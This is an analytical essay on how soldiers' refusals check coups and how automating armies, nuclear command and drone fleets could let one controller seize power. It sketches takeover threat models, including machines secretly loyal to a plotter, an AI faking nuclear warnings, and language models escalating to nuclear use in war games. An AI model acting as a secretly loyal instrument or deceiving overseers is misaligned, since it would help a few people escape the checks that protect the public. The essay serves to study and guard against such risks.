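On 19 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, announced that they had taken over from President Gorbachev, whom they had confined to his holiday home in Crimea. They sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto one outside the Russian parliament to denounce the coup, and state television showed it that evening. Some tank crews went over to his side. The plotters wanted to storm the parliament the following night, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused and several army commanders held back. Officers had good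 reason to exaggerate their reluctance afterwards, but the assault never took place. Three civilians had died by the time the defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August.

The refusals in Seoul are better documented because courts have spent nearly two years examining them. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could make him lift it by a majority vote. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon's martial law claim* (2026), judges believed testimony that he told commanders to break down the doors, "even by firing guns if necessary", and drag out the people inside. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, names some of the officers and officials who got in his way:

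- Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval military helicopters needed to cross Seoul's airspace, refused it three times because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for. This delayed them by 40 minutes.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out. He told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands.
- Colonel Yoon Bi-na and the six other members of her legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers.
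- Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, got a phone call from the president himself telling him to help with arrests, and didn't act on it.

At about one in the morning, roughly two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. The helicopters' 40-minute delay was about a quarter of that time.

Many people obeyed. Police sealed off the Assembly, and a special forces unit broke its windows and cut its power. A court sentenced the unit's commander to 12 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026). Some people both obeyed and refused. OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024) reported that Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun told a lawmaker within days that he had received the order to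 drag lawmakers out and had not passed it on. But The Asia Business Daily's *Airborne Brigade Commander Testifies "Yoon Ordered Lawmakers Dragged Out"... Yoon Directly Refutes* reports that an officer under Kwak's command testified that Kwak did pass it on, with a suggestion to use an axe on the door.

In September 2026 a Seoul court found that Kwak had played the leading role in trying to stop the vote and sentenced him to nine years. Choi (2026), in the Korean-language report *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, adds that the judges attributed the lack of direct force at the Assembly partly to citizens' resistance and partly to field commanders and soldiers carrying out their tasks passively. The check worked mostly through people who did their jobs slowly or badly. Yoon lost his office in April 2025 and is appealing a life sentence.

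In Beijing the army eventually obeyed. The Chinese government imposed martial law on 20 May 1989 to end student-led protests, but crowds surrounded the first columns of troops, which pulled back. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into the city. The leadership replaced him, and the 38th went in without him. A military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. On the night of 3 June soldiers shot their way to Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the number they killed range from a few hundred to a few thousand. Xu's refusal was braver and more explicit than most of those in Seoul, but his superiors had two weeks to find someone else and bring in units from other parts of the country, while Yoon had one night.

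Three cases can't show how much refusals matter in general. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53 per cent of the time and violent ones about 26 per cent. The nonviolent campaigns did much better when soldiers or police changed sides, though this is probably partly because soldiers are quicker to desert a ruler who is already losing, as Singh's account would predict.

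### Command as a network

Torges pictures an army as a network of nodes. An order such as "take and hold this island" enters at the top, and each node breaks it into smaller orders for the nodes below, down to steering a particular ship to particular coordinates. If a hacker has got into a node near the top, or the general there is staging a coup, the nodes below can stop a bad order by refusing to carry it out.

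A soldier may hesitate over an order, and replacing soldiers with machines that faithfully carry out every order removes that check. Torges thinks this replacement has begun among those who apply force directly. In the US Air Force's plans for "loyal wingmen", one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones that take the place of human wingmen. A drone mothership would go further by accepting an order like "suppress the air defences in that sector" and dividing up the work itself. Other machines might then direct the motherships, and so on upwards, until one person commanded an entire force that did exactly what he ordered. The network would then have a single point of failure, meaning one person, account or component whose compromise would hand over control of the whole force.

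The danger grows long before every soldier is replaced. To attack with a thousand single-pilot aircraft, a plotter would need the cooperation of a thousand pilots. If each pilot directed five drones instead, the plotter would need 200 pilots to send out a thousand drones. If one officer directed 20 motherships with 50 drones each, the plotter would need only that officer. Torges therefore measures the risk by how few nodes control a decisive share of the force.

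The events in Seoul suggest that people away from the front line can also check a commander. Those who obstructed Yoon included an airspace controller, several lawyers and a senior intelligence officer. Software could clear a flight plan in a second, and an army might automate that job for sensible reasons years before it had a robot that could storm a building. Torges expects pressure to automate command as well as fighting, but a country that tracked only the replacement of front-line soldiers could miss the loss of people like these.

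### A hundred units

Suppose a commander orders 100 units to attack a parliament, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that they all obey is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so at least one unit will refuse in about 63 per cent of such attempts. If identical machines that reliably obey replace the units, the chance that all obey is close to 100 per cent.

Machines that sometimes refuse would still behave differently from people. Suppose all 100 machines run the same software, which refuses in 1 per cent of situations. They would then all refuse or all obey together. The average refusal rate would be one in a hundred, as with the human units, but the whole force would obey the commander 99 per cent of the time instead of 37 per cent.

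This arithmetic overstates what a single refusal can do and understates the chance of many. One refusal in a hundred seldom stops anything, because the commander can send the other 99 units. If refusals were independent, the chance of ten or more would be less than one in ten million. Refusals aren't independent, however, which is why they can stop coups. Soldiers grow up with the same history, learn the same law, see the same broadcasts and watch one another. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) attributes the refusals in Seoul partly to four decades in which South Korea had held people to account for past abuses, a cause that acts on the whole army at once.

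The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on this watching. In a version of his example, one of 100 units refuses without any encouragement, another refuses after seeing one refusal, another after seeing two, and so on up to the last, which refuses after seeing 99. All 100 end up refusing. If the commander replaces only the unit that needed to see one refusal with an obedient machine, the first unit still refuses, but no other unit sees enough refusals to join it. Replacing 1 per cent of the force therefore increases the number of obedient units from none to 99.

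This example shows why the check could weaken much faster than the number of soldiers falls, although real soldiers are not so neatly ordered and a real cascade of refusals could usually continue in more than one way. Engineers could try to copy the cascade by making every drone stop when one refuses an order, but an enemy might then ground the whole fleet by faking a single refusal.

### Would much be lost?

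Soldiers have carried out so many atrocities that their ability to refuse orders may not be much of a check. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion ordered his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, but offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen out of nearly 500 accepted at first. The battalion shot about 1,500 people. Robots would hardly have done worse, and in some wars they might do better, because a drone doesn't loot or take revenge for a dead friend.

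This is a serious objection to the claim that soldiers protect people in general, but it has less force against the narrower claim that they make it hard to seize a state. A coup has to succeed quickly, against people whom many soldiers regard as their own, while everyone is unsure who will be in charge next week. Soldiers are most likely to hesitate under those conditions, and their hesitation does the most damage to the coup. Even in Beijing, where the army finally obeyed, the leadership lost two weeks and had to worry about which units to trust, and an army of machines would have removed both problems.

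A better objection is that machines could be made to refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do. A robot has no career to protect, and its makers could test it in 10,000 simulated coups before anyone relied on it, which nobody can do with a brigade. If it passed, a president would know that an order to attack parliament would fail, and might never give it.

A machine meant to refuse unlawful orders would still have to recognise them, and Yoon, an elected president, backed his order with an official decree. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule that the decree was illegal. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, the legal director of an army corps, reached the same conclusion the night it was issued and told her superiors, and according to Won the corps sent no troops. A machine might judge as well as she did, but if it didn't, every copy would make the same mistake at the same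 time.

The builders would also have to program military robots to put the law above the commander. In the interview, Davidson warns that it might be legal under current law to program the robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

A machine's behaviour after it refuses an order also matters. In Seoul, the soldiers' passivity was enough because Yoon needed them to act. In Davidson's example, 10 per cent of an army's machines are secretly loyal to a plotter, and they win because the other 90 per cent do nothing when the constitutional situation becomes confusing. A seemingly cautious rule that machines stand down in a crisis would give a small force the inaction that plotters need from the rest of the army. To protect the government, machines would have to fight for it, but few people would be comfortable with robots that decide for themselves when a coup has begun.

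Soldiers, unlike machines, may also refuse an order because they fear being punished for obeying it. When a Seoul court sentenced Yoon in February 2026, it held that people who knew nothing of the plan beforehand could still be accomplices if they recognised its purpose while taking part, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026). The next Korean colonel ordered to join a coup will remember that ruling, but the threat of 12 years in prison cannot deter a drone. The engineers and officials who set the drone's rules could be punished, but they would have done their work long before the coup and might not have known what it was for.

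### The people who would remain

Even a heavily automated army would need people for some time to repair its machines, move its ammunition and plan its operations, and these people might refuse orders in the soldiers' place. Their refusal could be a strong check over months, because drones soon become useless without batteries or spare parts. It would be a much weaker check on a coup carried out in one night, because mechanics could have charged the batteries the day before without knowing about the plan. Support staff can stop a quick attack only if the machines need something from them while it is under way, as the helicopters over Seoul needed Kim's approval.

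Military AI so far leaves people in their jobs but can profoundly alter the choices they make there, according to the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025). The Pentagon's AI service, GenAI.mil, has reached 1.5 million users (Nichols 2026, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*). Staff officers who rely on AI may come to defer to it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared models reduce the variety of judgement that lets some people notice what the models miss. Colonel Yoon's seven lawyers would in effect have had one opinion if they had all asked the same AI whether they could seize the servers.

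People can also keep their posts but lose all influence. *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion article in Military Times, describes the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation machine whose operators had to confirm each treatment. The machine stopped so often for trivial reasons that they got used to pressing a key to continue. Six patients received overdoses, and three died. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation raises the same concern about requiring operators to approve a thousand targets in a day. In a 12-hour shift, they would have 43 seconds for each.

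### How one would notice

The most useful measure would be the smallest number of people who could send a decisive force into their own capital without anyone else's help. A defence ministry could estimate this number by imagining such an order and listing everyone who would have to act before the first weapon arrived, including the people who clear flights and give legal advice. If the number fell from 2,000 to 40 in five years, the check on the commander would be disappearing, regardless of the army's size.

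Existing rules might not reveal whether this check has been lost. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* quotes the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". One commander's judgement about a thousand drones might satisfy that requirement. The ministry would also have to test whether the remaining people still exercised any judgement, by slipping plainly unlawful orders into realistic exercises and recording how many they stopped. Operators who approved all of these orders would not be checking their commander in practice.

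How much replacing soldiers weakens the check on their commander depends heavily on which jobs the machines take. Automating a navy's minesweepers would do little to help its commander stage a coup. Robots that guard the parliament, the broadcasters or the army's headquarters would help him far more, even in small numbers, and so would software that let his office move troops without asking anyone. The most worrying case would be a leader who bought machines to do a job that his soldiers had recently balked at.

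## What access to a nuclear arsenal would give one controller

Firing a nuclear missile takes far fewer people than sending an army into the capital. In practically every nuclear-armed state, the head of state alone appears to have the authority to order a launch, according to the historian Wellerstein (2020). A ruler therefore doesn't need advanced AI to have sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons. It is much less clear what he could achieve with them beyond mass destruction.

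### Four kinds of access

"Access" to nuclear weapons can mean several things, and each leaves the holder short of something.

| Kind of access | Who might have it | What he still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to order a launch | A president | Crews who carry out the order |
| Physical custody | A general whose troops guard a warhead depot | Codes, and perhaps a missile |
| Influence over warnings and advice | A company whose AI interprets satellite data | A president who acts on the advice |
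| The ability to disable other states' weapons | A hacker inside a rival's launch communications | Certainty that it will work when he needs it |

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had custody of about 1,900 long-range warheads but no authority to launch them, because Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine had given up all the warheads by 1996.

Influence over warnings is harder to notice. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, and the screens showed a Soviet attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic exercise produces the same data as an attack. Somebody had to look beyond the data to see the mistake. A plotter whose secretly loyal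 AI interpreted the warnings could deliberately cause a similar false alarm.

A controller wouldn't need to get into the launch system. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and that many ordinary military networks feed into them. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped a report they received. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's early AI projects, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces* that machine learning now contributes to many such systems, though they assume it mostly does supporting work such as predicting when parts will fail.

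False warnings could start a war, but they would be a poor way to take power because the plotter could not control what the other side did next.

### From the president to the launch crew

The American president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) traces this authority partly to the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief and partly to ordinary laws. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), the president doesn't have to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike, and nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop the order.

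In outline, a launch has four steps:

1. *Decision.* A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase that holds the attack options and a means of communication. The president may confer with advisers first.
2. *Authentication.* An officer in a military command centre asks for a code, and the president answers from a card that he is supposed to carry at all times.
3. *Transmission.* The command centre sends a coded order to the crews. Arms Control Today (2018) describes a Navy aircraft, the E-6, that is meant to keep the president in touch with the nuclear forces during an attack.
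4. *Launch.* The crews check the order against codes of their own. In an underground missile post, two officers must then act together.

This last step is an example of the *two-person rule*, which forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. A *permissive action link* is a lock that stops a weapon from being armed without a code from higher command. The Kennedy administration ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, where it worried about allied troops and rogue officers.

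Authentication confirms who gave the order, and the locks stop an officer from arming a weapon on his own. These safeguards make it harder for others to use the weapons without authority, but they don't protect anyone from the president. They would help a president who wanted to become a dictator by keeping the arsenal under his control.

Missile crews could still refuse an order to launch. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later forced him out. A missile squadron has five underground posts, and commands from two of them are enough to launch its missiles, so a single crew with doubts can't stop an attack. Senior officers who might hear the president's plan first would have more time to object. James Schlesinger, Nixon's last defence secretary, later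 said that in 1974 he had told commanders to check with him before acting on an unusual order from the president, though he had no legal power to block one.

A usurper would start in a weaker position than a sitting president. Reeves, the head of an AI project in Forethought's fictional scenario, surrounds the White House with robots, but missile crews would have no reason to take his orders. He would have to capture a president willing to read out a code, persuade the military that he now held the office, or have already replaced the people in the chain of command.

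### Russia and China

Russia has three nuclear briefcases, held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Outsiders don't know for certain whether one of them is enough to order a launch. Orders pass through the General Staff to the crews, so the generals are more closely involved than in the United States. The Soviet Union also built a system called the "dead hand" to ensure retaliation if its leaders died in a first strike. By most accounts it was only partly automatic, with a few officers in a bunker making the final decision.

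In China the decision to launch belongs to the top party leadership, in practice to Xi Jinping as chairman of the Central Military Commission. The way China stores its weapons has been an additional safeguard. Kristensen and Korda think it still keeps the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, so people would have to fetch and fit the warheads before a launch and would have time to ask questions. This safeguard may be weakening, since they estimate that up to 34 warheads were with operational forces in January 2026.

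Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally they keep updating, give these estimates for the start of 2026:

| State | Deployed on missiles or at bases | Usable stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
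| India | about 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| **World** | **about 4,012** | **about 9,745** | **about 12,187** |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are ready to fire at short notice, nearly all of them American or Russian. The figures for several countries are little better than educated guesses, and even the American and Russian ones have become harder to check since New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals, expired in February 2026.

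### Do nuclear threats make others obey?

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help a state coerce others, in research that led to their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. They separate deterrence (persuading someone not to do something) from compellence (making someone do something, such as give up land). In a set of 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001, states with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for states without them.

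Nuclear powers may make harder demands, so their poor record at coercion doesn't mean that owning a bomb makes threats less effective. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the record in two ways. A nuclear weapon is poorly suited to seizing the thing in dispute because it tends to destroy it. Using one would also bring such severe retaliation, disgrace and loss of allies that few governments believe an attacker would do it over anything short of survival. Threats to defend oneself are easier to believe, which is why deterrence works better.

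Other researchers disagree. Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to achieve its aims. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear states tend to do better in crises against opponents without nuclear weapons. Counting threats can also miss the most successful coercion, because a government frightened of its neighbour's bomb may give way before anyone makes a demand.

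I think Sechser and Fuhrmann are probably right about ordinary states, but their evidence applies less well to a single controller. Nuclear threats are hard to believe partly because voters, allies and officials could turn against a leader who carried one out. A ruler who needed none of these people might be readier to carry out a threat, and those he threatened would know it, although the attack would still destroy whatever he wanted to own.

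### Why a ruler can't govern with them

Suppose a ruler demands a tax worth 1 from a city worth 100 to him. If the city refuses and he destroys it, he loses 100 and never gets the tax. Destroying it makes sense only if it frightens other cities into paying more than 100 that they would otherwise have withheld. A brutal enough ruler of a very large territory might do this once, but he couldn't keep doing it, because each destroyed city would leave him with less to rule.

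A nuclear threat is also useless against individuals. If a teacher prints an illegal newspaper, the ruler can't punish her with a warhead without also killing the informers and tax collectors he relies on. He needs to find out who she is and send a person or a drone after her.

The United States is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war. After bombing Japan, it governed the country, but it relied on several hundred thousand troops and the existing Japanese civil service to do so. Historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed to Japan's surrender, because the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in the same week.

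The August 1991 plot against Gorbachev shows how little a nuclear arsenal helps in a coup. The plotters cut off his communications, including his nuclear briefcase, and the defence minister, who was one of them, had his own briefcase. The coup failed within three days because they couldn't get soldiers to storm the Russian parliament building. The Soviet Union then broke up even though it had tens of thousands of warheads.

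Nuclear weapons could protect a ruler from foreign invasion. If he had seized a nuclear-armed state, and foreign governments believed the crews would obey him, they would be very reluctant to invade. North Korea's ruling family controls its people with police, informers and prison camps, while perhaps 60 warheads discourage foreign intervention. Nuclear weapons could therefore make a dictatorship in one country much harder to remove, but they would not help its ruler govern other countries.

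### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

To rule other nuclear powers against their will, a controller would have to take away their second-strike capability. That standard is very high because even a few surviving weapons could deter an attack. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to risk losing even one major city to do so.

Suppose a rival has 200 launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average 200 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*²⁰⁰.

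| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attack with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of a rival's 200 launchers would still leave the rival able to retaliate about seven times out of eight. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker could miss only about one launcher in 20,000.

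Firing several warheads at a launcher raises the chance of destroying it, but only if the attacker knows where it is. If one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher, three independent shots have a 99.9 per cent chance. But if the attacker knows where only 98 per cent of 200 launchers are, an average of four will survive however many warheads he fires at the rest.

The table assumes independent failures, but real failures often have a common cause. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a hidden flaw makes the attacker's tracking software miss 40 of the 200 launchers, and that otherwise it finds them all. On average it misses four, or 2 per cent. If each launcher had an independent 2 per cent chance of being missed, the chance of destroying all 200 would be under 2 per cent (0.98²⁰⁰). With the shared flaw it is 90 per cent, but if the attack fails, the attacker faces 40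 launchers instead of a handful.

When failures share a cause, total success is more likely at a given average accuracy, but failure is much worse. Those odds might tempt a controller who is willing to gamble. He would have trouble telling whether the chance of a hidden flaw was one in ten or one in two, because he couldn't rehearse on the real launchers. If all his analysts were copies of one AI, they might well overlook the same flaw.

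He would also have to repeat this success against every nuclear-armed rival. A ruler of the United States would face eight other nuclear states. Even with a 90 per cent chance of disarming each, he would have only a 43 per cent chance of disarming them all (0.9⁸). Some of the eight might submit without a fight, but others might launch when they saw the first attack begin.

### Finding what others hide

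Mobile launchers survive mainly because they move. If a satellite spots a launcher on a lorry and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could, if the roads allow, be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. A warhead that destroys launchers within 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres, so the attacker would need some 45 warheads for one lorry. If AI could track the lorry continuously and steer the missile in flight, the attacker might need only one, so continuous tracking matters much more here than a bigger arsenal.

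Shanahan considers AI that could reliably locate mobile launchers and submarines especially destabilising, because a state that lost confidence in its ability to retaliate might strike first. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making arsenals easier to destroy. But Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter concluded in 2016 that the United States probably could not deny China the ability to retaliate.

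The 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show how much a technical lead is worth, suggests that mobile missile launchers are hard to find and destroy. The coalition controlled the air and flew roughly 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile launchers, but a later US Air Force survey couldn't confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors have improved enormously since then, so a modern search would probably go better. Submarines are harder still to find, because the oceans are vast and water blocks most of the signals that would reveal a launcher on land.

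Defenders can also respond, and often more cheaply:

- *Decoys* multiply the targets. If a state adds 800 convincing dummies to its 200 launchers, the attacker has to hit 1,000 objects or tell them apart.
- *Mobility* makes information go stale. A launcher that moves at random every few hours also prevents the attacker from learning its routine.
- *Hardening* puts missiles in reinforced silos or tunnels, so that only a very close hit destroys them. It doesn't hide them.

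China has been building large silo fields, which force an attacker either to find out which silos hold missiles or to attack them all. Advanced AI would help defenders too, for instance by searching their own forces for patterns that an attacker could use to find them. Fearon expects such countermeasures to defeat even superintelligence, which nobody can confirm because superintelligence doesn't exist yet. But the defender needs only one kind of launcher to survive, so the attacker must succeed almost perfectly against every kind.

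### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. If 200 launchers each carry one warhead and each have a 1 per cent chance of surviving the strike, the chance that no warhead gets through is 13 per cent without a defence. A defence that stops half of the warheads launched in response raises that chance to 37 per cent (0.995²⁰⁰), and one that stops 99 per cent raises it to 98 per cent (0.9999²⁰⁰). This is the best argument that a strategic monopoly might be possible, because neither the strike nor the defence would have to be perfect.

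Today's missile defences fall far short of that. The United States has 44 interceptors to protect its territory from long-range missiles, and they have hit their targets in little more than half of their pre-planned tests. The Trump administration wants a much larger system called Golden Dome, with an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). A rival can respond by putting several warheads on each missile, along with many light decoys such as balloons, which follow the same path through space as a warhead. Rivals would also see such a system being built years before it worked.

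### Cutting the chain of command

An attacker could try to stop the launch order from reaching the 200 launchers instead of destroying them. A single failure in the command system could then keep all of them from firing. If the attacker had an even chance of disabling the whole system, the chance of retaliation in the 99 per cent case would fall from 87 per cent to about 43 per cent.

States guard against this with backup communication routes, such as the E-6 aircraft. They can also authorize lower-ranking officers to launch if the leadership is lost, or automate part of the decision, as the Soviet Union did with its Dead Hand system. Rendall and colleagues note that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. If a leader in AI seemed close to disabling everyone's deterrent, rivals might therefore adopt arrangements that make retaliation more certain but also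 make accidents more likely.

Secret control over a rival's launch system would be hard to use for coercion. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay pointed out that this kind of attack works only while the victim doesn't know about it, but a victim has to know about a threat to give in to it. If the controller told Beijing that its missiles wouldn't fire, Chinese engineers would immediately start looking for the fault. If he kept quiet, Beijing would have no reason to give in. He might be tempted to attack while his advantage lasted, without being sure that it was real.

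### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

A ruler who had dismissed most of his advisers would depend heavily on the quality of his AI's advice. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a war-game study from King's College London, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once.

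Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a simulated accident replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew about the accident.

The study became known for the figure of 95 per cent, or 20 of the 21 games. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats, in 95 per cent of games, and that tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, had been used by the end in 95 per cent. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to the signals. Both figures are shares of games, not of decisions, and neither measures how many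 games ended in the destruction of cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed two less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 up to that level.

Threats seldom worked in the games. Opponents backed down after a quarter of the 268 nuclear moves, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. This resembles Sechser and Fuhrmann's result, but language models' responses to threats are poor evidence of how people respond.

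For a ruler, the most worrying finding may be how much GPT-5.2's behavior changed with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, mostly because it held back. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two. Even so, an official who tested the model only in slow crises would have underestimated how aggressive it could be.

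Critics have questioned both the design of Payne's war game and the headlines about it. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects to the game's accident rule, which could only make things worse and produced two of the three all-out wars. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe their own war game, in which AI players at first avoided war but did stage nuclear demonstrations. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI models to escalate. Another commentary in War on the Rocks calls Payne's work more careful than its coverage and warns against concluding that AI will necessarily make military decisions more dangerous.

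Twenty-one games is a small sample, no people played the same scenarios for comparison, and newer models have replaced these three. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He is concerned that AI already advises the people who make strategy.

### What pledges of human control leave open

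Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in favour of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which lists none from Israel or North Korea. President Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. In the defence act for 2025, the US Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated that it would keep a human in the loop in all cases when informing and executing those decisions.

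States haven't agreed on definitions for the terms in these statements, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to enforce them. A 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where states might have made progress, ended without a final document. Even if states agreed on rules, inspection would be difficult. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that inspectors can count silos from space but can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs, and that a determined state could disguise the code.

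A government could also keep its word and still leave the human with little to do. The article describes a hypothetical system that automates every step from the satellites to a confident recommendation for the leader. The leader makes the final decision, but all his information about the situation comes from the machine.

Even a perfectly enforced pledge would not prevent one person from controlling the arsenal. The pledges rule out a launch that no person ordered, but a president who orders a launch alone, against all advice, complies with all of them. The American wording does seem to forbid replacing the launch crews entirely with software, since people must also carry out the order. But it sets no minimum number of people, so one loyal officer at a console might be enough.

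A law that required a second official to agree would address this directly but would cause some delay during an attack. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a narrower bill since 2016, but it has never passed. It would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

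## What a drone fleet would give one controller

Unlike a nuclear warhead, a drone could kill a teacher who prints an illegal newspaper without hurting her neighbours. A single controller could therefore use drones to police and occupy a place as well as attack it.

In a CBS News interview on 27 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined "10 million drones all coordinated by one person or a small set of people" (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Hours earlier, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei later repeated the point in a remark about one leader with ten million drones, which Business Today reported in March.

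Amodei, who was defending his company in a contract dispute, thought America might need such a fleet if its adversaries had one. He wanted people to settle first who would control it and "who can say no". He said that today's AI was nowhere near reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he was not talking about the partly autonomous ones in use in Ukraine.

Ukraine claims to make about ten million drones a year, but nobody has shown that one person can command that many.

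### From one order to many machines

Most military drones still need at least one trained operator each to steer them through all but the simplest tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). Even at one operator each, ten million drones would need ten million operators, about five times as many people as serve in China's armed forces.

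Suppose a ruler orders his fleet to keep everyone out of the government quarter until morning. To do this without pilots, the machines need four abilities:

1. *Interpreting the order.* Software turns the sentence into instructions that a machine can check, such as which streets to close, what counts as entering, and what to do to someone who enters.
2. *Dividing it into tasks.* The software assigns drones to particular corners and bridges, and keeps some in reserve while others charge.
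3. *Coordinating.* The drones share what they see. If one crashes, its neighbours spread out to cover its corner.
4. *Navigating and targeting on board.* Each drone finds its way even without a satellite signal, and works out whether the shape below is a person, a dog or another drone.

The Pentagon is paying companies to work mainly on the first three. Its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. In January the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that accepts orders by voice, text or touch. One sample order in the guidance is for the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a certain line.

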